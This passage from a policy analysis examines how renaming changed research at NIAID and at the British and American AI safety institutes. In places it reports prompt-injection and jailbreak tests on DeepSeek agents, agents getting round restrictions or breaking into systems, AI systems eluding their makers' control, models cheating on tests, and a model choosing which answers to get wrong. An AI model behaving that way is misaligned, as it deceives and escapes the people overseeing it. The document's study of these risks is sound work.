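NIAID objected that the periods were unequal, but the adjustment shows that this accounts for only part of the decline. Its other objections are more serious. The microbiologists had looked at grants from four review panels, while 21 panels handled applications in bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did so in 2004. They had also searched a database of grant abstracts for particular words, which are an unreliable sign of what a grant studies. For example, more abstracts contained the word "plague" than there were grants to study the plague bacterium.

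According to NIAID's own figures, its budget outside biodefence grew from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005. Research project grants outside biodefence rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, a decline NIAID attributed to rising costs and a flattening budget. Biodefence grants rose from 82 to 887 between 2000 and 2005. NIAID argued that the biodefence money was additional, and that without it the NIH would have received about $1.5 billion less in 2003.

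This is a strong answer to the charge that biodefence took money from the rest of the institute, but a weaker one for the fields that worried the microbiologists, because the total for all infectious diseases can grow while a small part of it shrinks. NIAID did report a rise in bacterial physiology grants across all panels, but it did not separate biodefence work from the rest.

Some of the growth in biodefence research also came from relabelling existing work. Before 2003, general microbiology funds paid for much of the research on anthrax and plague. The new biodefence budget then took over these studies, which freed general funds for other organisms. The biodefence category also covered more than 50 organisms, including those that cause influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning, so scientists who studied these could benefit without switching to anthrax. NIAID's spending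 on salmonella research outside its own laboratories rose by 270% between 2000 and 2004, and the institute credited biodefence money with much of the increase in this and similar research.

NIAID compared the scientists who were changing field to the influenza researchers who took up SARS when that disease appeared, and said that biodefence offered experienced people new questions. Grant counts cannot show how many scientists moved, because a new anthrax grant might go to a former salmonella specialist or to someone who had always studied anthrax. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists had joined the criticism and that the director, Elias Zerhouni, had agreed to meet the organisers.

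### A choice between two grant calls

A simple model can show when a researcher would stay, relabel or redirect. Suppose a microbiologist studies drug resistance in common gut bacteria and can apply to either a general call or a biodefence call. All the numbers are invented and in thousands of dollars. The value of an application is:

chance of success × (size of grant + interest − cost of switching)

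Interest is the monetary value the microbiologist places on doing the research. The formula includes the cost of switching only if the application succeeds, because scientists don't buy equipment for a project without a grant.

The microbiologist has three options:

- **Stay.** The general call offers $500,000 with a 20% chance of success. The microbiologist's interest in the current project is worth 200 and there is nothing to switch, so the value is 0.20 × (500 + 200) = 140.
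- **Relabel.** The biodefence call offers $1 million. Reviewers might fund the same project if the proposal stresses that an attacker could use resistant bacteria, but the fit is imperfect, so the chance is 15%. Adjusting the project's description and reports costs 20. The value is 0.15 × (1,000 + 200 − 20) = 177.
- **Redirect.** A new project on anthrax fits the biodefence call better and has a 30% chance. But it interests the microbiologist less (50), and a secure laboratory and new training cost 600. The value is 0.30 × (1,000 + 50 − 600) = 135.

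The microbiologist relabels. Changing one number at a time gives different results:

| Change | Stay | Relabel | Redirect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 177 | 135 | Relabel |
| Reviewers are stricter, so the relabelled project has a 10% chance | 140 | 118 | 135 | Stay |
| The biodefence grant is $1.5 million | 140 | 252 | 285 | Redirect |
| Switching costs 300 | 140 | 177 | 225 | Redirect |
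| Anthrax interests the microbiologist as much as the current project | 140 | 177 | 180 | Redirect |

A larger grant makes both relabelling and redirection more attractive. With the other starting values unchanged, redirection becomes the best choice only when the grant exceeds $1.28 million. A funder that wants new research might do better to pay for the secure laboratory, which helps only those who switch. Stricter reviewers stop the relabelling in this example, but the microbiologist then returns to the general call instead of switching to anthrax.

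The model assumes that a dollar of grant money is worth a dollar to the researcher, and it leaves out the option of applying to both calls. It also treats relabelling and redirection as separate, though a researcher who sincerely adds one anthrax experiment to an old project may be doing both.

Early-career researchers are likely to respond differently. A new doctoral student with no laboratory to re-equip and no reputation in another topic might face a switching cost of only 100, which would raise the value of the anthrax project to 285 and make it the best choice even at the original grant size. A funder could therefore change a field considerably over ten years even if few of its established scientists changed topic.

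## Britain's institute before and after it was renamed

Official language should be most likely to redirect research at a public institute, because ministers can instruct its staff, whereas funders have to persuade scientists to take up a new topic. The British institute is a good test because ministers changed its name and mandate on the same day, and it has published research both before and after the change.

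### The mandates of 2023 and 2025

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023 to explore "all the risks" of advanced AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described these as ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

The plan that the UK government presented to Parliament that month added privacy harms, psychological effects and systemic discrimination. The government also suggested, but did not commit to, projects such as tools to detect bias in training data and ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create. National security was in the plan from the start. Ministers argued that only governments could run some tests, because these required very sensitive knowledge.

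In February 2025 Kyle removed bias from the institute's priorities, and the UK government announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been among its 2023 evaluation priorities. Kyle may have ruled it out to reassure people who suspected the institute of policing opinions.

Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and named several partners in defence and intelligence, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and the National Cyber Security Centre. Some of these partnerships were probably not new, since Kyle (2025) wrote ten days later to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the institute would "continue to work closely with partners across government".

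The letter is a better guide to the mandate than the press release, which did not mention loss of control. Anyone who read only the press release could reasonably have concluded that the mandate no longer covered it. But Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. He cited the 2025 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

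The one direct order in the letter is Kyle's instruction that the institute take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The 2023 plan already covered open models, so the new part was the country of origin. The institute has since tested several Chinese models, including Kimi K3 in July 2026, jointly with its American counterpart. It might have done so without the order, since Chinese companies now make the best open models.

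### Whether the work changed

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release announcing the new team. In the written statement DSIT published later that month, he said the name reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start.

The table compares the eleven areas in AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, with the institute's earlier programme, meaning its November 2023 plan and what it had published by the time it was renamed.

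| Area in May 2025 | Earlier programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of whether models help with cybercrime | Kept |
| Dual-use science | Tests of whether models help with dangerous biology and chemistry | Kept |
| Criminal misuse | Cybercrime only | Added |
| Autonomous systems | Tests of whether models can deceive operators or copy themselves | Kept |
| Human influence | Tests of persuasion, manipulation and psychological effects | Kept |
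| Societal resilience | Grants for outside researchers from October 2024 | Added as an area of the institute's own research |
| Science of evaluations | Research on better tests | Kept |
| Capabilities post-training (getting a model's best performance) | Work on tests that underestimate models | Kept |
| Safeguard analysis | Attacks on companies' safeguards | Kept |
| Control (restraining models that may be misaligned) | Safety cases about loss of control from August 2024 | Added as a separate area |
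| Alignment | Safety cases about loss of control from August 2024 | Added as a separate area |
| None | Bias and discrimination | Dropped |
| None | Privacy harms | Dropped |
| Parts of human influence and societal resilience | Disinformation and effects on democracy | Narrowed |

Kyle was mostly right about the existing work. Seven of the eleven areas continue work from the earlier programme, and only one of the four new areas, criminal misuse, came from the ministerial announcement.

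The societal resilience team is hard to explain by security framing. AISI called it "a new research activity for 2025" and gave it subjects such as labour market disruption and overreliance on AI. In introducing the team, AISI mentioned chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools. These are social harms by almost any definition. Ministers had excluded bias by name, and the institute seems to have read the exclusion narrowly.

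AISI was probably already planning its control and alignment teams before the renaming. Its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in both teams on 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after Kyle's speech, and a government body rarely designs new teams and starts recruiting for them within a month. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started a safety case team shortly after he joined and later split it into several.

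The criminal misuse team is the clearest example of new work. Its researchers worked with government partners to write requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without its auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set, which they gave to a range of models. Another model graded each response as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or substantial help.

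This measures whether a model complies, not whether its help makes anyone more capable of committing crimes. AISI acknowledged that limit and planned to compare the models' help with what people could find by searching the internet. The method closely resembles the institute's older tests of misuse, so a researcher could have moved to the new team without learning a new field.

Two features of the agenda limit what the comparison can show. AISI wrote that it had adjusted its programme to changes in AI and to "government and international priorities". The agenda also uses a sentence about government priorities to introduce the future plans for each of its ten areas. Since the wording is identical for alignment and crime, the sentence reads more like a standard caution than a sign that ministers steered any particular topic.

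The secrecy is a more serious problem. AISI said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it left out the details of its work on dual-use science. The agenda might look the same even if the institute had moved twenty people to classified work for the Ministry of Defence.

Growth also made it easier for the institute to add subjects without dropping existing ones. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and AISI's *About* later listed more than 100 technical staff.

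### What the institute published

A research agenda describes intentions, so it helps to look at output as well. AISI's blog lists 97 posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. The institute's own labels are not much use for counting posts by topic, because 27 posts have no label and "Organisation" covers both partnership announcements and an investigation of an alignment failure.

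The count below therefore assigns each post one subject, based on its title and summary. A post about a method belongs under a particular risk if its title or summary names that risk, and otherwise under general testing. Posts about grants, partnerships, meetings or general plans belong under the institute itself, even if they concern alignment. Undated posts are placed in time by their position in the listing.

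| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and cyber security, including safeguards | 2 (8%) | 19 (26%) |
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 (4%) | 17 (24%) |
| Effects on people and society | 1 (4%) | 7 (10%) |
| General testing, methods and tools | 11 (44%) | 14 (19%) |
| The institute itself | 10 (40%) | 15 (21%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Only four of the earlier posts are about a particular risk, too few to establish the balance between risks before the renaming. The percentages for all three kinds of risk rose because the institute's early posts were mainly about itself and its tools. The count does show that research on loss of control remained in public view once the institute had "security" in its name.

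In the first year after the renaming, seven posts dealt with loss of control and alignment and six with misuse. Since then, ten have dealt with loss of control and alignment and thirteen with misuse. The change is due to cyber security. All nine posts since the renaming that are mainly about AI in cyberattack or defence appeared more than a year after Kyle's speech.

The models had become much better at hacking, which is a better explanation than the new name. In the spring of 2026 the institute reported significant progress by Claude Mythos Preview on multi-step simulated attacks, and then that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. Any government testing body would have wanted to write about those results. The institute may have done as much cyber testing in 2025 and kept the results private.

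Three of the 72 later posts cover criminal misuse: an introduction to the team's work, a description of efforts against AI-generated child sexual abuse images, and a framework for measuring how much AI helps with fraud and cybercrime. That is a small share for a team that ministers put at the centre of their announcement, although much of what it finds presumably goes to the police and the Home Office.

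Blog posts are a crude measure. One may summarise a year's research and another a week's, and a one-sentence summary can leave out half of what a study is about. Several of the classifications are also debatable. A study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, counts here as an effect on people because the institute's human influence team published it, but many researchers would call it alignment. Moving that post would make the totals eighteen and six, and loss of control would look neglected only after many such changes.

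### Alignment in a security institute

The 2023 plan did not name alignment among its evaluation priorities or possible research projects. The 2025 agenda gave alignment its own section, with the aim of keeping AI systems honest as they develop into superintelligence. Alignment was therefore more prominent in the institute's written plans under the security name than when the institute opened.

The alignment team explained its plans to other researchers in a post the day after the agenda came out. AISI described the team's purpose as "reducing risks to safety and security" from AI systems that pursue a seriously harmful course of action outside human control. Apart from the words "and security", this is an ordinary description of research on loss of control.

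The team starts with a proposed way of aligning a model. The researchers sketch the safety case a company would have to make if it relied on that proposal, and look for steps in the argument that lack evidence. They then try to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist in another field, such as theoretical computer science, could solve without first becoming an expert on alignment. The institute pays for some of this outside work through its grants.

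Their main example is debate, a form of training built around a game that an AI system should win by giving honest and accurate answers. A company that used it would have to defend four claims:

- The training has taught the system to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers if the system plays it well.
- The system will behave in much the same way once people are using it.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

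A known problem with the claim that the game rewards correct answers is that a dishonest player can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest player would need exponentially longer to refute it. Dishonesty might then be the better strategy. The team hoped to fix this with a new version of the game, which might require strict assumptions about how stable the system's reasoning is.

The claim about being right most of the time has a different weakness, because an advanced model might be able to choose which answers it gets wrong. Standard learning theory treats these failures as random. If a proof guarantees correct answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and ε is 0.1%, a model that gives a million answers could be wrong in a thousand of them. It could save those errors for when they would do the most damage.

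Security engineers think in much the same way, because they must assume that an attacker will look for the weakest point. The control team plans to study which lessons from defending against human intruders carry over to AI agents. Alignment and control research therefore fits in a security institute, and the staff did not have to distort their work to put it there.

Irving and colleagues published the original proposal for debate in 2018, five years before the institute existed. The most likely reason the institute studies debate is that it hired Irving.

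The institute used more security language when it addressed potential applicants for its alignment grants. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security" even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. A researcher in the field would recognise these as the usual questions of control and alignment. "Collective security" is broad enough to cover nearly any serious harm, so the phrase excludes little that the team would otherwise have funded.

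Not everyone at the institute adopted the new vocabulary, either. In May 2026 the institute listed among its research *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving. The paper attributes the urgency of alignment to the tasks people are handing over to AI agents, and it discusses social norms and institutions, whereas a security official might have discussed adversaries.

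The alignment team did lose people later, but because of concerns about the state of the science rather than the renaming. Some of the founders of Resolution, the non-profit that Irving now leads, came from the team. The founders wrote that alignment might not be ready in time for superintelligence and that the AI companies' experiments were unlikely to provide enough confidence in advance.

### Where the work on bias went

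Critics of the renaming had different concerns. Khlaaf (2025), in a statement for AI Now, focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory. She expected the government to shift its attention to using advanced AI in defence, and warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to systems being approved before they were ready. For example, attackers might extract the sensitive data used to train such systems. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships.

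Her last point was timely, because the government announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the renaming. A different part of Kyle's department had negotiated the deal, but the institute also depends on companies for access to their models. The specialists The Independent quoted had objected to the loss of research on bias, but Khlaaf did not.

The institute seems to have done little research on bias before it was renamed. None of the 25 posts from that period mentions bias in its title or summary. An update on its tests in May 2024, when the Conservatives were still in office, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, along with safeguards. The closest it came to studying social harm was a survey on whether people want AI to behave like a human. Ministers mainly displaced planned research, though bias researchers who had hoped for jobs or grants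 under the plan lost that chance.

Some closely related work on bias and democracy appeared afterwards. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, published in September 2025, examined the fear that biased or invented answers could mislead voters. It studied how people in Britain used AI for political information and how this affected their knowledge. The research looked at the general election of July 2024, so it may have begun before Kyle's announcement, but AISI was still able to publish it under the security name.

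In his letter, Kyle named two places for the work on bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on AI assurance, which was meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He gave no budget or timetable for either.

These programmes were not close substitutes for what the 2023 plan had promised. The challenge supported people developing remedies for bias and discrimination. The institute can test leading models before companies release them, and a grant scheme cannot give its winners that access. If a new model discriminated against some users, the institute would be better placed to find out before the public did.

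It is also unclear whether the programmes still run. In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, and made the culture department responsible for online safety and for misinformation, another part of the institute's original mandate. It did not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, the professional body for computing, reported that one programme for public trust and safety in AI across the economy was still waiting for official confirmation of its new department. That description is close to Kyle's account of the assurance work.

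## The US institute and its successive names

The American institute has had three names in three years. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed both its name and its mandate. In autumn 2026 its name changed again, but its mandate stayed almost word for word the same. Comparing the two changes helps separate the effect of the name from the effect of the mandate.

### The AI Safety Institute

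President Biden's executive order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set out eight principles, the first of which was that AI "must be safe and secure". The same week, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Its tasks were to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers study emerging risks and known impacts.

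Loss of control was a secondary concern from the beginning. Biden's order defined a class of powerful models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, enable serious cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. But the institute's first draft guide for developers of such models dealt with misuse. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, sent comments on that draft to the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, in September 2024. When the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety, it described his job as testing models for capabilities of national security concern.

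In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. Much of the US institute's public work would therefore have fit a name that included "security".

### The consortium's new agreement

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with his own. In the new order (Federal Register, 2025), he gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

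An early effect appeared in the institute's consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that had agreed to help with its research. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in Wired's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful AI Models* that NIST had sent members a revised agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", in order to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

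The new phrases came from Trump's January order, which called for AI systems free from ideological bias and stated a policy of American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Within about six weeks, this language appeared almost unchanged in a working agreement with researchers.

It is much less certain that any member changed its research. Under this kind of agreement, a federal agency can contribute staff and equipment but not money, so a university group that studied fairness lost a reason to bring that work to NIST when the word disappeared, but it did not lose a grant. The new name cannot have been the cause either, because the institute kept the name AI Safety Institute for another three months.

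### Standards and "demonstrable risks"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He gave the centre a mandate that was largely about national security, although he had complained that people used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

SSTI, a non-profit that follows American science policy, reproduced the new mandate when Lutnick announced it. The current version is on the centre's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The table shows both alongside the 2023 tasks.

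| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards | Same |
| Risks to study | Emerging risks and known impacts | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Same |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
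| Foreign systems | Not mentioned | Their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and possible backdoors | Same |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Same |
| Loss of control | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change. Its president, Brad Carson, said that the attention to security vulnerabilities and to both domestic and foreign models showed an understanding that innovation and security belong together. He was concerned about whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority.

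The mandate's three examples follow "such as", so the list is open, and the room for loss-of-control research depends on the word "demonstrable". In 2025 a tester could show that a model gave useful advice on a cyberattack, while concern about loss of control rested mostly on arguments about future systems. A cautious official would probably have avoided the subject. But "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence without excluding any topic, so loss of control could qualify once somebody demonstrated it.

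The centre's mandate also includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Researchers who study whether a model is hiding its aims from its developer face much the same technical problem. But this instruction applies only to adversaries' systems, so the centre would need authority from another part of the mandate to investigate an American model that deceived the American company that built it.

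The consortium kept "Safety" in its name until May 2026, almost a year longer than the institute. When NIST announced the change, it said the consortium would focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on aspects of measurement and evaluation. The original five working groups had covered risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. The evaluation work fits easily under the new description, but synthetic content, which NIST had already removed from the members' agreement, does not.

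### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that the order was meant to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". A week earlier, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, so a researcher with an existing federal grant could continue the same project under the same wording. "Super intelligence", or SI, has the same definition that US law already gives AI, though Trump gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress.

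Agencies adopted the term unevenly. NIST's topic page about AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order but still links to the agency's "AI Risk Management Framework". The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, renamed its AI area *Super Intelligence*. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI", although Trump had called people who did not use the new term "the enemy".

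One NIST project is an unusually clear example of relabelling. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. By the time it published the findings in November, the subject had become "super intelligence incidents" (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The workshop took place months before Trump signed the order, so the new term cannot have influenced what the participants discussed.

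The centre's name changed more than the order required. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the Center for SI Standards and Innovation, but it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which puts innovation before standards and adds one letter to the old initials. The National Security Agency used the new name in a press release on 20 October, before the Associated Press reported it in November. The mandate hardly changed apart from the substitution of SI for AI. The centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", whereas the 2025 text named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

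The new term makes counting words a less reliable way to study official language. Safety researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a possible future system that surpasses people at nearly everything, and many doubt that people could control it. In federal documents, the term now also covers spam filters. A search of those documents for "super intelligence" would show a huge increase in October 2026, with no matching increase in attention to loss of control. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

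Still, some people have taken the term literally. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, renamed its AI policy programme five weeks after the order. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond defines super intelligence as persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways, and calls AI that automates its own research an urgent question of national readiness. Hammond attributes the renaming to progress in AI, but the timing and the two-word spelling suggest that the order also influenced it. If more organisations read the term this way, the change in vocabulary might eventually direct some attention to the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

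The White House has mainly used the term when describing AI development as a race. The headline of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, is "America is in a race for Super Intelligence." The site also repeats the Action Plan's sentence about the largest AI ecosystem, but lists "security rewards" among the benefits.

### What the centre has published

The table sorts the centre's recent public work, as listed on NIST's website, by main subject. It includes two items the centre produced with other bodies.

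| Main subject | Items | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 5 | Publications on automated benchmarks, statistics and monitoring after release; a post on cheating in tests of agents; the international network's list of good practices |
| Chinese models | 3 | Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, with the British institute, Kimi K3 |
| Standards for agents | 1 | An initiative to make agents secure and able to work with one another |
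| Misuse | 1 | A draft guide to uplift studies |
| Loss of control | 1 | Guidance on incidents in training and testing |
| Partnerships | 4 | Agreements with AI companies, with the non-profit OpenMined and with the government's purchasing agency; the renamed consortium |

Measurement is the largest technical category, and probably the least sensitive to politics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, invited comments on how to make test results valid, transparent and reproducible. Governments need this work whether they want safe models or want to prove that their own models are the best.

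The Chinese evaluations are the clearest case of redirection. In late 2024 the institute's published tests covered American models, but the three recent model evaluations in the table all cover Chinese ones, which is consistent with the 2025 mandate. The centre still tests American systems, though the public sees less of that work. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release, and that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directives.

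Testing a foreign model can still produce knowledge about safety. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. In one experiment, testers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on the leading American models. In another, a common method of getting round safeguards led that model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

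The first experiment tested whether an agent keeps to its user's intentions under attack, which is close to alignment research. The centre also counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, a test with little purpose outside national rivalry. Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The framing of AI as a race between countries affected which models the centre chose and how officials used its findings, but the security experiments would have been much the same for a model from any country.

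Work on misuse has continued under all three names. The institute was drafting a guide to misuse risk in 2024. On 24 November 2026 the centre issued a draft guide to uplift studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment until February 2027. Earlier guides in the series had numbers such as "NIST AI 800-2", while this one is "NIST SP 2400-801", perhaps because the old prefix contained "AI".

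The loss-of-control guidance is more surprising, because the centre's mandate does not mention the subject. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies, which released it in October 2026. It covers "SI control incidents", in which agents take significant real-world actions that their user did not intend, such as getting round restrictions or breaking into other systems. The agencies advise organisations on how to prepare for, contain and report these incidents, especially during testing.

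Such an incident is not necessarily a full loss of control, since people may be able to stop the agent. The guidance covers emergency procedures rather than why agents behave this way or how to train them differently, so it belongs more to control research than to alignment. But it shows that a security agency can take up the subject without a safety mandate requiring it. The agency probably did so because the risk had become demonstrable. By September 2026, reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control had become alarming enough for Trump to ask the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing".

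The post about cheating is harder to classify, because many researchers would call such cheating an alignment failure, while the centre treats it as a problem for the accuracy of evaluations. Counting it under alignment would raise the total for alignment and loss of control from one item to two, which is still fewer than the evaluations of Chinese models.

### Leadership, money and the White House

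The centre is small for its responsibilities. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Garance Burke's Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. Kelly left in February 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

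Two former officials told Burke, on condition of anonymity, that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. Trump had chosen a head for the force in early October (Chen, 2026, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

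The centre seems to have stopped publishing assessments of particular models. Congress began asking why in August. The latest assessment on the centre's page covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and the joint test of Kimi K3 dates from July. ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad, since the guidance on control incidents had come out less than three weeks earlier and the draft on uplift followed two weeks later.

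Congress could make the centre harder to redirect by putting it into law. In 2024 senators from both parties proposed this for the institute in the Future of AI Innovation Act, but that Congress ended without passing it. Members have since proposed the same for the renamed centre. A statute could fix the centre's tasks and perhaps require it to publish, so that a commerce secretary could not rewrite the mandate in a press release. It would not guarantee a budget or a permanent director. It could also make the present omissions permanent if Congress copied the 2025 mandate.

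### Separating the name from other causes

The autumn 2026 renaming is the best test of the effect of a name alone, because so little else in the mandate changed. So far, the new name has had almost no effect. The centre continued its work on misuse and measurement, and its work on loss of control responded to incidents that had happened before the order. But only two months have passed, and a name might influence who applies for jobs at the centre more than what its present staff do.

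The 2025 renaming is harder to interpret because Lutnick changed the mandate in the same statement. The instruction to assess adversaries' systems is enough to explain the evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick could have given it to a body called the AI Safety Institute. The British institute also tests Chinese models, under a different name and a different government. Fairness and synthetic content were removed from the consortium's agreement before the institute was renamed. The new administration's policy probably caused both changes, rather than one causing the other.

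Lack of staff and money would limit the centre whatever it was called. A team with $10 million a year cannot evaluate every important model, so each Chinese system it tests displaces other work. A larger budget would reduce that displacement without any change in rhetoric.

Limited capacity or political control could plausibly explain the halt to model assessments. Evaluating a model takes engineers, computing power and someone willing to approve the result, so a centre without a permanent director might well stop doing it while continuing to write guidance. Political control would produce a similar pattern, because a finding about a named company's product is far more likely to embarrass somebody than advice on statistics. The assessments had stopped by August, before the order on "super intelligence", and the former officials described the White House arrangement as recent. Informal pressure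 could have begun earlier, however, so the dates do not show which explanation is right.

Nobody has reported a case in which the White House changed or blocked a particular finding. If the assessments resume soon after the centre gets a permanent director, the staffing explanation will look stronger, but political control will be the better explanation if a fully staffed centre continues to publish guidance and no results about American models. Whichever explanation is right, outside researchers cannot check or repeat an unpublished evaluation, or use it to find weaknesses in a model that deserve further study.

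## Public grants for alignment research

Public institutes employ only a small part of the field, so governments reach most other safety researchers through grants, if at all. Grant calls are also good evidence because each one combines official language with a list of eligible topics and a sum of money.

### British calls before and after the renaming

The British institute opened one grant programme for outside researchers before ministers renamed the institute, and two afterwards. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate public body that funds ambitious research, started a larger programme in 2024.

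| Programme | Opened | Size | Purpose | Eligible topics | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | 2024 | £59m | Mathematical assurances about advanced AI | Mathematics, formal verification, use of AI in society | Several teams |
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | Up to £4m | "increase societal resilience to AI-related risks" | Misinformation, privacy, work, infrastructure, AI agents | 20 grants of up to £200,000 |
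| Challenge Fund | March 2025, after the renaming | £5m | "strengthen UK defences" | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Enough money for 25 to 100 grants |
| Alignment Project | July 2025, after the renaming | £15m, later £27m | Reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems" | Alignment and control, from any discipline | 60 grants, mostly £50,000 to £1m |

The largest programme, run by ARIA, began before the institute had "security" in its name. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the programme's budget at £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project eventually raised. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include experts in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Substantial public money for making AI reliable was therefore available before the rhetoric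 changed.

The Systemic Safety Grants were mostly about AI's risks to society. In May 2024 the UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited proposals from researchers "in any field" based in Britain. A notice for businesses in Northern Ireland, *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme*, described the full call that autumn. It named deepfakes and cyberattacks among the risks, and healthcare, finance and energy among the services to protect.

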